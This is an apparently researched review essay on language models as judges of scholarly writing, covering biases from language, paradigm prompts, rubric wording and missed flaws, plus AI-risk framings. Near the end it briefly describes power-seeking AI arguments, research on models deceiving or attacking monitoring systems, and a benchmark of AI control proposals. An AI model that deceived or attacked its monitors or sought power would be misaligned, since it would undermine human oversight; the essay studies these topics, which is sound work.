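*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a rarer kind of data, private ratings of individual articles. It compares scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with internal reviews of 58 articles from an information science department. Given the models used, the evidence is older than the paper's date suggests. The scores had moderate positive correlations with the reviews. Because the models did about as well with only the abstract as with the full text, Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores guesses, not evaluations.

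The models rarely gave low marks. Gemini gave three stars in 95% of 1,740 scorings when it received the articles as PDF files. Human reviewers thought one article's results were unlikely to matter outside the place where the research was done. The models also identified the limited scope, but still described the article as internationally excellent or considerably influential. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models treat every topic as important because authors present their topics that way, whereas human reviewers also draw on their field's view of what is interesting.

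The models' written reports repeatedly raised concerns such as sample size, response rates, reproducibility and whether findings would generalise. The human reviews were shorter and more specific. The models' concerns suit a survey in information science, but it's hard to see how response rates would apply to an essay on Kant. The models had received the REF criteria for the arts and humanities, which suggests that labelling the instructions as humanities criteria may not be enough to change how a model assesses an article. These 58 articles can't test that because they were not humanities articles.

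### Surveys, viruses and the word "we"

A model might also favour some topics and methods within a single field. Thelwall looked for this in the 73,489 life-science articles by finding which words were more common in the higher-scoring half than in the lower. The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Word in the title or abstract | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
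| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

An article that mentioned a questionnaire had about a one in four chance of scoring in the higher half. Part of the pattern is stylistic. "We" and "here", as in "here we show", were associated with high scores, and "was", "were" and "aim" with low ones. An author could change most of these words without changing the research.

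These figures alone can't separate bias from quality, because no expert had graded the articles. Research on viruses may have been better than research with questionnaires. The journals may also have differed in how selective they were, so Thelwall repeated the analysis within each of the 15 journals. "We" was still associated with higher scores in 11 of them, so selectivity is unlikely to explain the association. But even within a journal, authors who write "we" may do better research.

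Comparing two models gives firmer evidence of bias. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively generous scores to machine learning, while GPT-OSS-120B gave them to virus research. They can't both be right about the same articles, so at least one is biased, though the comparison doesn't show which.

Human assessors show some of the same preferences. Thelwall cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from the 2021 REF, which compared the words in titles and abstracts with the marks experts gave the articles. First-person wording was associated with higher marks, and terms related to education and qualitative research were associated with lower ones. A model that copied the experts perfectly would therefore also give qualitative work lower scores on average. The experts may have undervalued that work, or the qualitative articles may have been weaker. Thelwall says that whether the lower marks amount to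 a human bias is perhaps a philosophical question.

Agreement with experts therefore can't prove that a model grades humanities writing fairly, at least when the experts come from a broad panel whose members favour different methods. In the life-science tests within journals, the words "qualitative", "interviews" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores in one journal, so the results don't show a blanket dislike of qualitative research. An experiment on sociology also showed that a prompt can make a model favour one paradigm, so some of these preferences may change with the instructions.

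Thelwall also found that the models favoured different topics when they read the full text instead of the abstract. For example, articles about patients scored relatively lower with the full text. Most of the evidence on differences between fields comes from abstracts, so it may not apply to a judge that reads a whole essay. The five studies described so far are also not fully independent, because Thelwall is an author of all of them and they use closely related prompts.

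### The same paper in two languages

A better way to separate presentation from quality is to score the same research in two languages. Zhu, Jia and colleagues did this in *Does language bias GenAI academic evaluation in humanities and social sciences?* with 1,150 Chinese papers, 50 from each of 23 disciplines. All came from a database that accepts roughly one in 200 papers, and their authors had published abstracts in both Chinese and English. Two models scored each paper's title and abstract from 1 to 10 in each language, with instructions to disregard language.

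GPT-4o gave the English versions an average score of 7.16 and the Chinese versions 6.84, and it scored the English version higher for 86% of the papers. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, favored the Chinese versions, with an average of 7.14 for Chinese and 6.53 for English, and scored the Chinese version higher for 82% of the papers. Each model's preference held in all 23 disciplines. GPT-4o's preference for English was strongest in philosophy (Cohen's d = 1.61).

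The models' opposite results suggest that the cause lies in the models, since both should have marked the English abstracts down if those abstracts were worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect the training data. Because they switched the language of the prompt along with that of the paper, either could be responsible. They had no human scores to show which model's marks were fairer.

Although translation isn't a change of register, the results make it risky to generalise about register from one judge, because a preference this large can reverse when a different company trains the model. If the same is true of critical theory, one judge might mark it down and another might mark it up.

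Zhu and colleagues also analysed the comments in 540 of the evaluations. Both models were more critical of the English versions, even though GPT-4o scored them higher. Negative expressions made up 42% of GPT-4o's evaluative language about the English abstracts and 31% about the Chinese ones. It tended to hedge its criticism in English, with phrases such as "could benefit from". Someone who checked for bias by reading GPT-4o's comments alone would have concluded that it favoured Chinese.

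### Flaws planted in 40 papers

These comparisons don't directly test whether a model notices a bad argument. One experiment did, using 40 well-regarded Chinese papers, ten each from philosophy, sociology, education and psychology. Experts made two flawed versions of each paper. One had a scientific flaw, such as a missing check on the results or a claim changed to its opposite. The other had a logical flaw, such as policy recommendations that no longer followed from the findings.

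GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored all 120 versions out of 100. Twenty-four doctoral students from the four fields, all of whom had published good work, scored them on the same scale. Two students scored each version without knowing which version it was.

The students scored the originals significantly higher than both kinds of flawed paper, and the differences were large. With a general prompt, none of the three models scored the originals significantly higher than either kind.

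The researchers then told the models what to look for, such as the soundness of the arguments or the links between sections. This helped the models name the flaws. DeepSeek's detection rate for logical flaws rose from zero to 30%, and GPT-4.1's rose from zero to 15%. But GPT-4.1 hardly changed its marks, and Doubao raised its marks for the illogical papers by about 1.5 points. DeepSeek lowered its marks for the scientifically flawed papers considerably, but the comparison covered only flawed papers. Being told to look more closely might have led it to lower its marks for sound papers too.

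The models caught gaps in method significantly more often than unsound arguments. Standard methods come with standard checks, and a model can detect that one is missing, but no such checks exist for whether a claim about consumer culture or moral education is plausible. This matters for the humanities because much of a paper's quality depends on claims of that kind.

The models sometimes missed even large breaks in an argument. The experts replaced the closing section of a paper on Chinese aesthetics with an unrelated discussion of Chinese characters. Doubao described the paper as tightly structured and said the new ending echoed an earlier section. In a sociology paper, the experts swapped the examples supporting two claims, and all three models missed the swap. In a follow-up test, the models preferred some altered claims to the originals when shown both in context. The researchers attribute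 this to the altered claims being closer in meaning to the surrounding text. A judge that works this way would reward an argument for staying on topic, whether or not its steps follow.

The experiment included no engineering or natural science papers, so it can't show that models miss more flaws in the humanities than elsewhere. The judges tested by Chen and colleagues also missed most of the changes that made a claim broader than its evidence, in texts that were not specifically from the humanities. The prompts were simple, and the researchers present the results as a lower limit on what models can do. Stronger models have appeared since and may catch more.

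It is still the closest available evidence on how well models distinguish sound from flawed writing of this kind, because the human baseline shows that people could detect the flaws.

### Interpretations that go beyond the words

Much humanities writing argues for an interpretation, a claim about what a text or speaker means but doesn't say outright. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of how an AI judge scores such claims. The researchers divided interviews with eight mathematics teachers into 712 excerpts, and five models wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations through an Amazon cloud evaluation service, and trained human raters scored 60 of them.

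The judge ranked the five models in a broadly similar order to the human raters, with a correlation of 0.60. With only five models to rank, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. On individual interpretations, the largest disagreements are more informative:

| What the speaker said | The model's interpretation | Human raters | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
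| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes long experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

Both scores run from 1 to 5, and the judge's scores measure faithfulness to the source. The judge marked down the first interpretation for adding information the speaker hadn't stated. The human raters thought the addition was the point, since anyone who says "oh my god, that's a lot" is probably astonished. The judge gave full marks to the second interpretation, which stays close to the topic but tells the reader little. Han and colleagues found that the judge made the same two errors in other excerpts, penalising reasonable inferences and rewarding restatement.

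The researchers picked these excerpts because the disagreement was greatest, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. The human raters weren't very consistent either. A single rater's reliability was only about 0.5, so the researchers averaged the ratings of three. The judge also measured coherence, but this didn't help with individual excerpts because 59 of the 60 interpretations got the top score.

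If a judge treated philosophy essays the same way, it would score a cautious summary of Marx higher than an original reading of him. Both could be in the same register, so comparing average scores between registers would miss the error. The scoring criterion may be part of the cause. Amazon defines faithfulness as staying within the material provided and avoiding unsupported information, while the human raters were instructed to reward implied meaning. Under Amazon's definition, the judge had some reason to mark down a good inference.

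## Scoring instructions that favour one school of thought

Amazon's judge marked down good inferences partly because of how Amazon defined faithfulness. Many scoring rubrics, the written criteria a judge applies, also depend on words with more than one respectable meaning, such as "rigour", "evidence" and "clarity". If a rubric defines these words in a way that suits one paradigm better than another, a judge can mark down work from the other just by following instructions. The most direct evidence comes from sociology, where Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, had a model review the same articles from rival points of view.

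### One word, two kinds of rigour

Positivists believe that the social world follows regularities that science can measure objectively. Interpretivists believe that nobody can observe society from a neutral standpoint, and they study how people make sense of their own situations. Both value rigour, but Thelwall and colleagues point out that readers could take the word as a demand for reproducible results with as little subjectivity as possible, or for a coherent interpretation, rich context and reflexivity (attention to how the researcher's own position affects the findings).

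Suppose a researcher spends a year inside an AI company and concludes that its engineers treat safety tests as a formality. The study does badly if rigour means reproducibility, because nobody could repeat that year exactly, but it may do very well if rigour means reflexivity and attention to context. "Evidence" and "clear" are ambiguous too. Some readers would count an engineer's remark over lunch as evidence, while others would call it an anecdote, and "clear" can mean either quick to read or careful about distinctions.

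*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses its title phrase for cases where a judge settles on one meaning of a disputed term and skips the discussion people would normally have about it. The paper also describes "normative smuggling", in which a result that rests on a value judgement looks like a plain application of the rubric. One of its examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "valid justification", which political traditions interpret differently.

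Human reviewers also settle on one reading, often without noticing. The paper replies that a single model can apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, and that authors usually can't question it or appeal to a rival authority.

### One article, five reviewers

Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda tested whether a prompt could make ChatGPT a partisan reviewer. They asked ChatGPT 5 for pairs of sociological paradigms whose followers would consider each other's work worthless, and it listed eight pairs. It also wrote the database searches for recent articles in each paradigm. They took up to 100 articles per paradigm, 1,490 in all. They acknowledge that leaving such choices to a model would usually be unacceptable, but they wanted paradigms that ChatGPT was sure to recognise.

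GPT-4o-mini then scored each article's title and abstract from one to four stars. Every prompt contained the REF's guidance for the social sciences, and only the reviewer's role changed. One role was a neutral reviewer with no stated view. In the other four, the reviewer followed either the article's own paradigm or the rival one, with a plain version of each and an antagonistic version that also opposed the other paradigm. Because the model gives most articles three stars, the researchers averaged five scores for each article in each role.

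Plain followers of an article's own paradigm gave it the highest scores, but only slightly higher than the neutral reviewer did. Reviewers from the rival paradigm had a larger effect, lowering scores by more than same-paradigm reviewers raised them. For 14 of the 16 paradigms, the rival's antagonistic follower gave the lowest average. The neutral reviewer gave similar averages to both paradigms in most pairs.

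When prompted as an antagonistic follower of a paradigm, the model also gave that paradigm's articles lower scores than when prompted as a plain follower, which the researchers hadn't expected. It may have misclassified some articles as belonging to the rival paradigm, or scored more harshly in general once the prompt mentioned opposition. Some articles did belong to the rival paradigm. When Thelwall classified 200 of them without seeing their labels, only 66% fitted the intended paradigm and nearly a quarter fitted the opposite one. Only five of the 14 articles collected for queer and poststructuralist feminism were related to feminism at all.

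Such errors hide part of the effect. Let d be how much higher a follower of an article's true paradigm scores it than a follower of the rival. An article filed under the wrong side of its pair contributes −d instead of d, and one that fits neither side contributes roughly zero. If d is the same on both sides, and c and w are the shares of articles filed correctly and on the wrong side, then:

measured difference = (c − w) × d

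With c = 0.66 and w = 0.235, the measured difference would on average be only about 42% of the true difference. Results for individual pairs are even less reliable, because the share of misfiled articles varied from pair to pair.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote a short report with each score. Some reports praised an article for fitting a named paradigm, but the researchers found none that attributed a low score to a poor fit. One report with a two-star score called for deeper theoretical engagement and a more explicit challenge to existing paradigms. Another called for stronger methods and more empirical analysis, which could reflect a positivist standard or an ordinary weakness in the article. An author could not tell from such a report that the reviewer's assigned beliefs had affected the score.

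### Rival beliefs without their names

The second experiment addressed the doubts about the first. Thelwall and colleagues chose five pairs after checking them against the literature and refined the searches by hand. The prompts described each belief but didn't name the paradigm, and the partisan reviewer "attached less value" to the rival belief instead of opposing it. The table lists the pairs and shows how many of the 40 articles checked for each pair fitted the intended paradigm.

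| Belief | Contrasting belief | Articles | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivism: science can measure social facts objectively | Interpretivism: there is no neutral standpoint, and meaning arises in everyday interaction | 1,000 | 38 |
| Critical realism: social mechanisms are real, and science reveals them imperfectly | Radical constructivism: people produce reality together through discourse | 322 | 32 |
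| Marxist sociology: material relations and class determine social life | Cultural sociology: status and cultural habits follow their own rules | 1,000 | 34 |
| Materialist feminism: gender inequality has economic roots | Queer and poststructuralist feminism: language and culture create gender | 618 | 31 |
| Computational and network science: models reveal real social structures | Critical data studies: data and algorithms often carry hidden values | 1,000 | 38 |

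For seven of the ten paradigms, the opposing partisan reviewer gave the lowest average score. In six of those seven, the averages from the neutral reviewer and the paradigm's own follower were outside the 95% interval around that lowest score. The most extreme case was interpretivist work, which positivist reviewers scored much lower than the others did.

Marxist and materialist feminist articles, however, did not score lower when the prompt gave the reviewer the rival, more cultural belief. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have learned that cultural sociologists still accept materialist arguments. If so, a prompt's effect depends partly on what the model already associates with a school of thought, and someone writing a rubric couldn't predict that effect from the rubric's wording alone.

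Both experiments measured differences in average scores. No expert had graded the articles, so the results can't show whether a positivist reviewer also became worse at telling good interpretivist work from bad.

### Social models and hidden values

The pair closest to debates about AI risk is computational sociology and critical data studies. Computational sociologists use simulations, network analysis and machine learning to find patterns in social life, while scholars in critical data studies ask whose choices and interests shape the data. ChatGPT 5, which proposed this pair, summarised the critical scholars' view of the other side as "technocratic positivism" and the data scientists' view of the critical scholars as "anti-empirical obstructionism". Thelwall and colleagues doubted that the conflict was so sharp, and thought the two fields might differ mainly in methods and subjects.

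In the first experiment, articles in both paradigms got their lowest average score from the other paradigm's antagonistic reviewer. The second experiment sorted these articles more accurately. In a check, all 18 computational articles and 20 of the 22 from critical data studies fitted their paradigm. In that experiment, a reviewer instructed to believe that data and algorithms carry hidden values scored computational work much higher than one also instructed to value modelling less. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the critical perspective can complement computational research unless the reviewer takes a strong position.

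This penalty fell on the more technical of the two schools, so a rubric can disadvantage either side. The result also suggests that adding a concern to a rubric has a different effect from demoting a method. A funder could probably ask applicants to consider the values built into their data without lowering the scores of technical proposals much, but adding that modelling matters less would be riskier. A rubric that ranks conceptual critique below measurable progress has the same form as the partisan prompts, with the schools reversed. But these were sociology abstracts, and an argument about catastrophic AI risk could be scored differently.

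### A bias that a prompt can create

Thelwall and colleagues say explicitly that their results show prompts can induce a bias, not that ChatGPT already has one. The neutral reviewer gave the two sets of articles similar average scores, which is mildly reassuring. But the test used one small model released in 2024 and only abstracts from one field, and equal averages are fair only if the two sets were equally good.

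The experiments also varied the reviewer's beliefs while leaving the REF criteria unchanged. Defining rigour as reproducibility in a rubric would be a subtler intervention. Its effect could be smaller, or larger if criteria influence a model's scores more than the role it is given.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues produced a comparable bias in newer models by changing the criteria. Under their ordinary prompt, the models showed no significant preference between papers rewritten in native-like and non-native-like academic English. They then told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and overall presentation, without mentioning native speakers, and tested 126 papers. GPT-5.5 favoured the native-like version 6.8 times as often as it favoured the non-native-like one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Sonnet, 19.0% of papers passed the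 acceptance threshold only in their native-like version and 4.0% only in their non-native-like version, compared with 7.1% and 7.9% under the ordinary prompt.

Even under the ordinary prompt, the models' reviews praised the presentation of native-like versions more often and criticised it less, but this had almost no connection with the scores (a correlation of 0.04). The added instruction seems to have made the difference affect the scores. A criterion for clarity could likewise lower the scores of critical theory if a judge's reviews already describe the prose as difficult but its scores don't normally reflect this.

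### How closely judges follow the words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also alter the verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent, contradicted itself in 5.69% of cases, GPT-5 in 5.77% and the smallest Llama model in 66.29%. The Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no. An essay might therefore do better with a Llama judge if the rubric asks whether it is rigorous, and with an OpenAI judge if the rubric asks whether it lacks rigour.

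Even the numbers on a scale affect how judges score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their definitions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the judge's original scores better than scores from repeating the original test did, and the change affected every judge to some degree.

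Some judges, however, barely respond when the meaning of a criterion changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations but left the answers unchanged. Their judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, correctly changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. Another language model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them. It would be hard to bias or correct such a judge by rewording its rubric.

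The stronger models in the style experiment clearly responded to their instructions, so the wording of a rubric is a source of bias in their scores. The size of the effect has to be measured for each judge.

### What neutral wording fixes

Neutral wording avoids adding a preference, but it doesn't remove one the model already has. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried shorter and plainer versions of their review prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model favoured the confident version of a paper over the hedged one by 9.0 to 1 with the usual prompt, 8.8 to 1 with a brief one and 7.4 to 1 with a minimal one. The models that Langfeldt and colleagues tested kept bringing up sample sizes and response rates even under the REF's own criteria for the arts and humanities.

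A rubric can also be neutral because it leaves the decision open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list criteria without explaining how to trade one off against another. Suppose an essay gets 9 for originality and 4 for rigour, while a technical report gets 6 and 8. If w is the weight on originality and 1 − w the weight on rigour, the essay wins when:

9w + 4(1 − w) > 6w + 8(1 − w), or w > 4/7

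If a rubric names two criteria without saying how to weigh them, either response could win, and the judge has to choose the weights. Better reasoning can't recover a rule that the rubric omits. In the paper's tests, even a frontier reasoning model left out the premise about how to trade off the criteria when the rubric didn't give one.

A more precise rubric can make AI judges agree more with each other without detectably changing their agreement with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges from three companies disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. For medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly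 improved.

Greater agreement among judges could make a problem harder to see. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses an experiment in which judge models disagreed on 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The paper treats such disagreement as a sign that several moral positions are reasonable, and argues that agreement might be more troubling because it would suggest that only one reading is correct. This argument goes too far for factual errors, where judges should agree on the right answer. It is more persuasive for a term like "rigour", which five judges could all interpret as reproducibility.

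A fixed scoring specification has the same limitation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a method that turns a rubric into such a specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. The method made GPT-4o-mini's scores less sensitive to rewording or reordering the criteria. But if the specification defines rigour too narrowly, the judge will apply that narrow definition more consistently.

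Definitions can settle which meaning of a word applies, but they leave borderline cases. If a rubric's definition of rigour includes reflexivity, the judge still has to decide whether two paragraphs about the researcher's background are enough.

### Several rubrics instead of one

Another approach is to give each school of thought its own rubric. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) compares rubrics generated from several roles with rubrics generated from a single voice. In one experiment, a model tests a rubric for gaps by writing an answer that meets every criterion but is deliberately poor in whatever the rubric leaves out. This test could show, for example, that a rubric written by engineers would pass an essay that misuses the theory it cites.

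Scores from different rubrics still have to be combined into one decision. Suppose an essay scores 9 and a report scores 6 on a rubric written by critical theorists, while the essay scores 4 and the report 8 on one written by engineers. The report wins on the average, by 7 to 6.5, but the essay wins if each text keeps its best score, by 9 to 8. Choosing between these rules therefore also means choosing whose standards count. Keeping the best score also means that a single lenient rubric can give a weak argument a high score.

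A funder could rank each school's work separately instead of combining scores, but it would then have to divide the money between the schools and assign each proposal to one of them. Assigning texts to schools is hard. Even with hand-refined searches, 13% of the checked articles in the second sociology experiment didn't fit the paradigm they were meant to represent.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes another option from content moderation. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and cases with conflicting verdicts go to human reviewers. For research proposals, this would catch borderline cases but could miss a stable bias. Sonnet favoured confident papers under every neutral prompt, so paraphrases alone would probably flag few of the affected papers. The versions of the instructions would need to differ in meaning, with one defining rigour as reproducibility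 and another defining it as reflexivity and coherence.

Another objection is that no rubric can be neutral. The paper draws on Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from a partial position, and Sandra Harding, who argued that inquiry becomes more rigorous when it includes perspectives it has tended to exclude. On this view, the REF's promise to assess all types of research equally can't settle what equal treatment requires. Thelwall and colleagues expect the guidelines to be reasonably neutral but concede that the wording is necessarily vague and that assessors may apply it with the biases of their discipline.

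Every rubric involves choices, as the objection says, but some choices favour one side much more than others do, as the partisan prompts did. Thelwall and colleagues recommend neutral prompts unless there is a clear reason not to use them. A funder that wants measurable results has such a reason and can state it, so that a critical theorist knows before applying how the judge will interpret "rigour".

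Positivists and interpretivists could probably both accept a criterion based only on whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. This would avoid much of the dispute over evidence, but models have lacked the skill to apply it. In the experiment with flaws planted in 40 papers, telling GPT-4.1 to check whether the arguments were sound hardly changed its marks.

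## Critical and technical accounts of AI risk before automated judges

Humanities scholars and technical researchers often disagree about what the danger from AI is and how to write about it. If automated evaluators applied one side's standards to both, they could influence which dangers people study and take seriously. So far, few of these evaluators are given humanities writing about AI risk. The first benchmark for judging AI safety research contains only short proposals for technical projects, and the experiments on AI peer review use scientific papers.

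### Two accounts of the danger

In technical writing, the central danger is usually a capable system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument into six steps. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill. People have strong incentives to build them. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. Some of the systems in use then seek power in harmful ways, they end up disempowering humanity, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold, and multiplies them:

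0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. A reader who thinks the third step is half as likely as he estimated can halve the total without disputing anything else.

Technical agendas divide the problem into tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on assessing the risk of losing control, defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified.

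Critical accounts of AI risk start from institutions. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford describes AI as an extractive industry that depends on minerals, low-paid labour and other people's data. She draws on visits to sites including a lithium-mining town in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres concentrate on ideology. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres believe these movements inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that AI developers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for present harms.

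Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson take a position between the two in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*. They accept that technical work on safety matters, but object to technologists alone deciding which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. On this view, a system could do exactly what its developer wanted and still be dangerous.

| | Misaligned systems | Power and extraction |
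|---|---|---|
| The problem | A system pursues goals that nobody intended | A few institutions decide what AI is for, and others bear the costs |
| Its cause | Training that fails to instil the intended goals | Concentrated ownership, cheap labour and an ideology that justifies both |
| Usual evidence | Experiments on models, forecasts, formal argument | Documents, interviews, site visits, history |
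| Usual remedy | Better training, testing and monitoring | Regulation, accountability, systems with a narrower purpose |

The two framings don't correspond neatly to two registers. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and his report is a philosophical argument with numerical estimates. Lazar and Nelson write plain editorial English, and parts of Crawford's book read like reportage. Gebru and Torres borrow from engineering the argument that nobody can properly test a system for safety if it has no defined scope. The research is also less divided than the public debate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, found a great deal of safety work on practical problems with current systems.

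If a judge scored *The TESCREAL Bundle* below Carlsmith's report, the cause could be the paper's accusation against AI developers, its use of documents instead of probabilities, or a real weakness in its historical argument, rather than its prose.

### Answers that train chatbots

Evaluators probably have their widest influence on arguments about AI risk through preference training, where they score chatbot answers rather than scholars' essays. For example, a user might ask whether talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. The chatbot generates two answers, and the evaluator's scores determine which one training reinforces.

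Some developers let a model choose between answers using written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a method in which a language model reads two answers and a principle drawn at random from a short list, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. The original principles mostly concerned harmful or unethical content and did not specify whether an answer should sound like an engineer or a social critic, so the model could still pick one style more often.

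Even a modest preference can have a large effect here. Common training methods reward the chatbot but also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of that trade-off is:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the original chatbot, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Suppose the original chatbot answers the extinction question in a humanities register one time in ten, and the reward model scores those answers 0.7 lower but otherwise scores all answers the same. With β at 0.5, the odds of a humanities answer fall by a factor of exp(1.4), or about 4, and the share of humanities answers drops from 10% to under 3%. With β at 0.1, the share drops to about one in 10,000.

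These numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of the ideal result. But the example shows why a penalty that would lower an essay's mark by less than a point could make a register nearly disappear from a chatbot's answers when users don't request it. Users could still ask for critical theory by name, since both of the answers compared would then be in that register.

### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

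Choosing research ideas is closer to what a funder or laboratory does. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models do this by comparing their preferences among proposals with scores from experienced safety researchers.

All the proposals are technical, and a language model wrote them. Baig and colleagues began with 93 human proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. These covered AI control (keeping untrusted systems safe), model organisms (deliberately misaligned models built for study) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform people). Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. One question was whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully after seeing records of its earlier interactions with that system.

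AI graders strongly influenced which proposals the human researchers saw. One grader cut the 80 proposals for each question to 20. Another model rated how similar each of these was to the human originals, from 1 (a different area of AI safety) to 5 (the same proposal). An AI agent then used the ratings as a sign of quality when it picked the final three. A proposal to interview data workers about their conditions would presumably have scored 1. The last step rewrote every proposal to 200–250 words under the same headings, which removed most of any remaining variation in register.

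Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least 2 points apart with strong confidence. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

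The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 did only narrowly better than that, and every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the choices on 77% of the pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

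The human figure needs careful interpretation. A reader in the LessWrong forum discussion under *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores and the models had not. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs from the same question. Afterward, their agreement was clearly above chance only when they felt strongly confident. Two of the ten researchers also supplied the preferred choice for 65 of the 92 pairs, so a model's low score may partly reflect a difference from those two people's taste.

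One of the models' errors is relevant to critical work about AI. The instructions told both the researchers and the models to judge the idea, not how well it answered the question, but the models still favoured proposals that answered the question closely. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

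Critical theorists often want to reject the question they are asked. If asked how to catch a model that plans to deceive its monitors, a critical theorist might propose studying why companies release models they can't monitor. A judge that rewards answers that stay close to the question would give this proposal a lower score even if it were written in plain technical English, because the bias would be against its framing.

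### Ideas with a measurable result

Models do far better on questions that experiments can settle. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and matched the best human expert, who used 2.3 times as much computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

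In Sherburn's TasteVal, a model can correct a bad idea after seeing it fail, while in TASTE it reads a proposal and has to predict what will happen or judge what matters. The weak results on TASTE therefore don't show that current models lack research ability in general.

Laboratories can also choose between safety ideas by measuring their results. In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents invented ways to reduce ten faults in models, including deception. The experiment scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's starting performance and a perfect score. If a model scored 60% on deception tests before training and 90% after, the method closed three quarters of the gap.

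A score like this can't penalise anyone's prose, because the evaluator never reads an argument. But an argument that a company's incentives will lead it to misuse an honest model has no gap to close, so it is never scored. If laboratories rely more on such scores, humanities work could lose influence even if no judge marks it down.

### Philosophical arguments with expert marks

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers philosophical criticism, which is much closer to humanities writing. It contains 951 critiques of short position statements on AI safety, ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind and related subjects. Many of the statements came from books, blogs, magazines or students' philosophy coursework. Experts scored each critique for overall quality and for features such as strength, correctness and clarity.

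To test a model, Cooper and colleagues compared its ranking of the critiques of each statement with an expert's. A wrongly ordered pair costs the model the difference between the expert's two scores:

loss = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |h_i − h_j|, summed over the pairs that the model put in the wrong order

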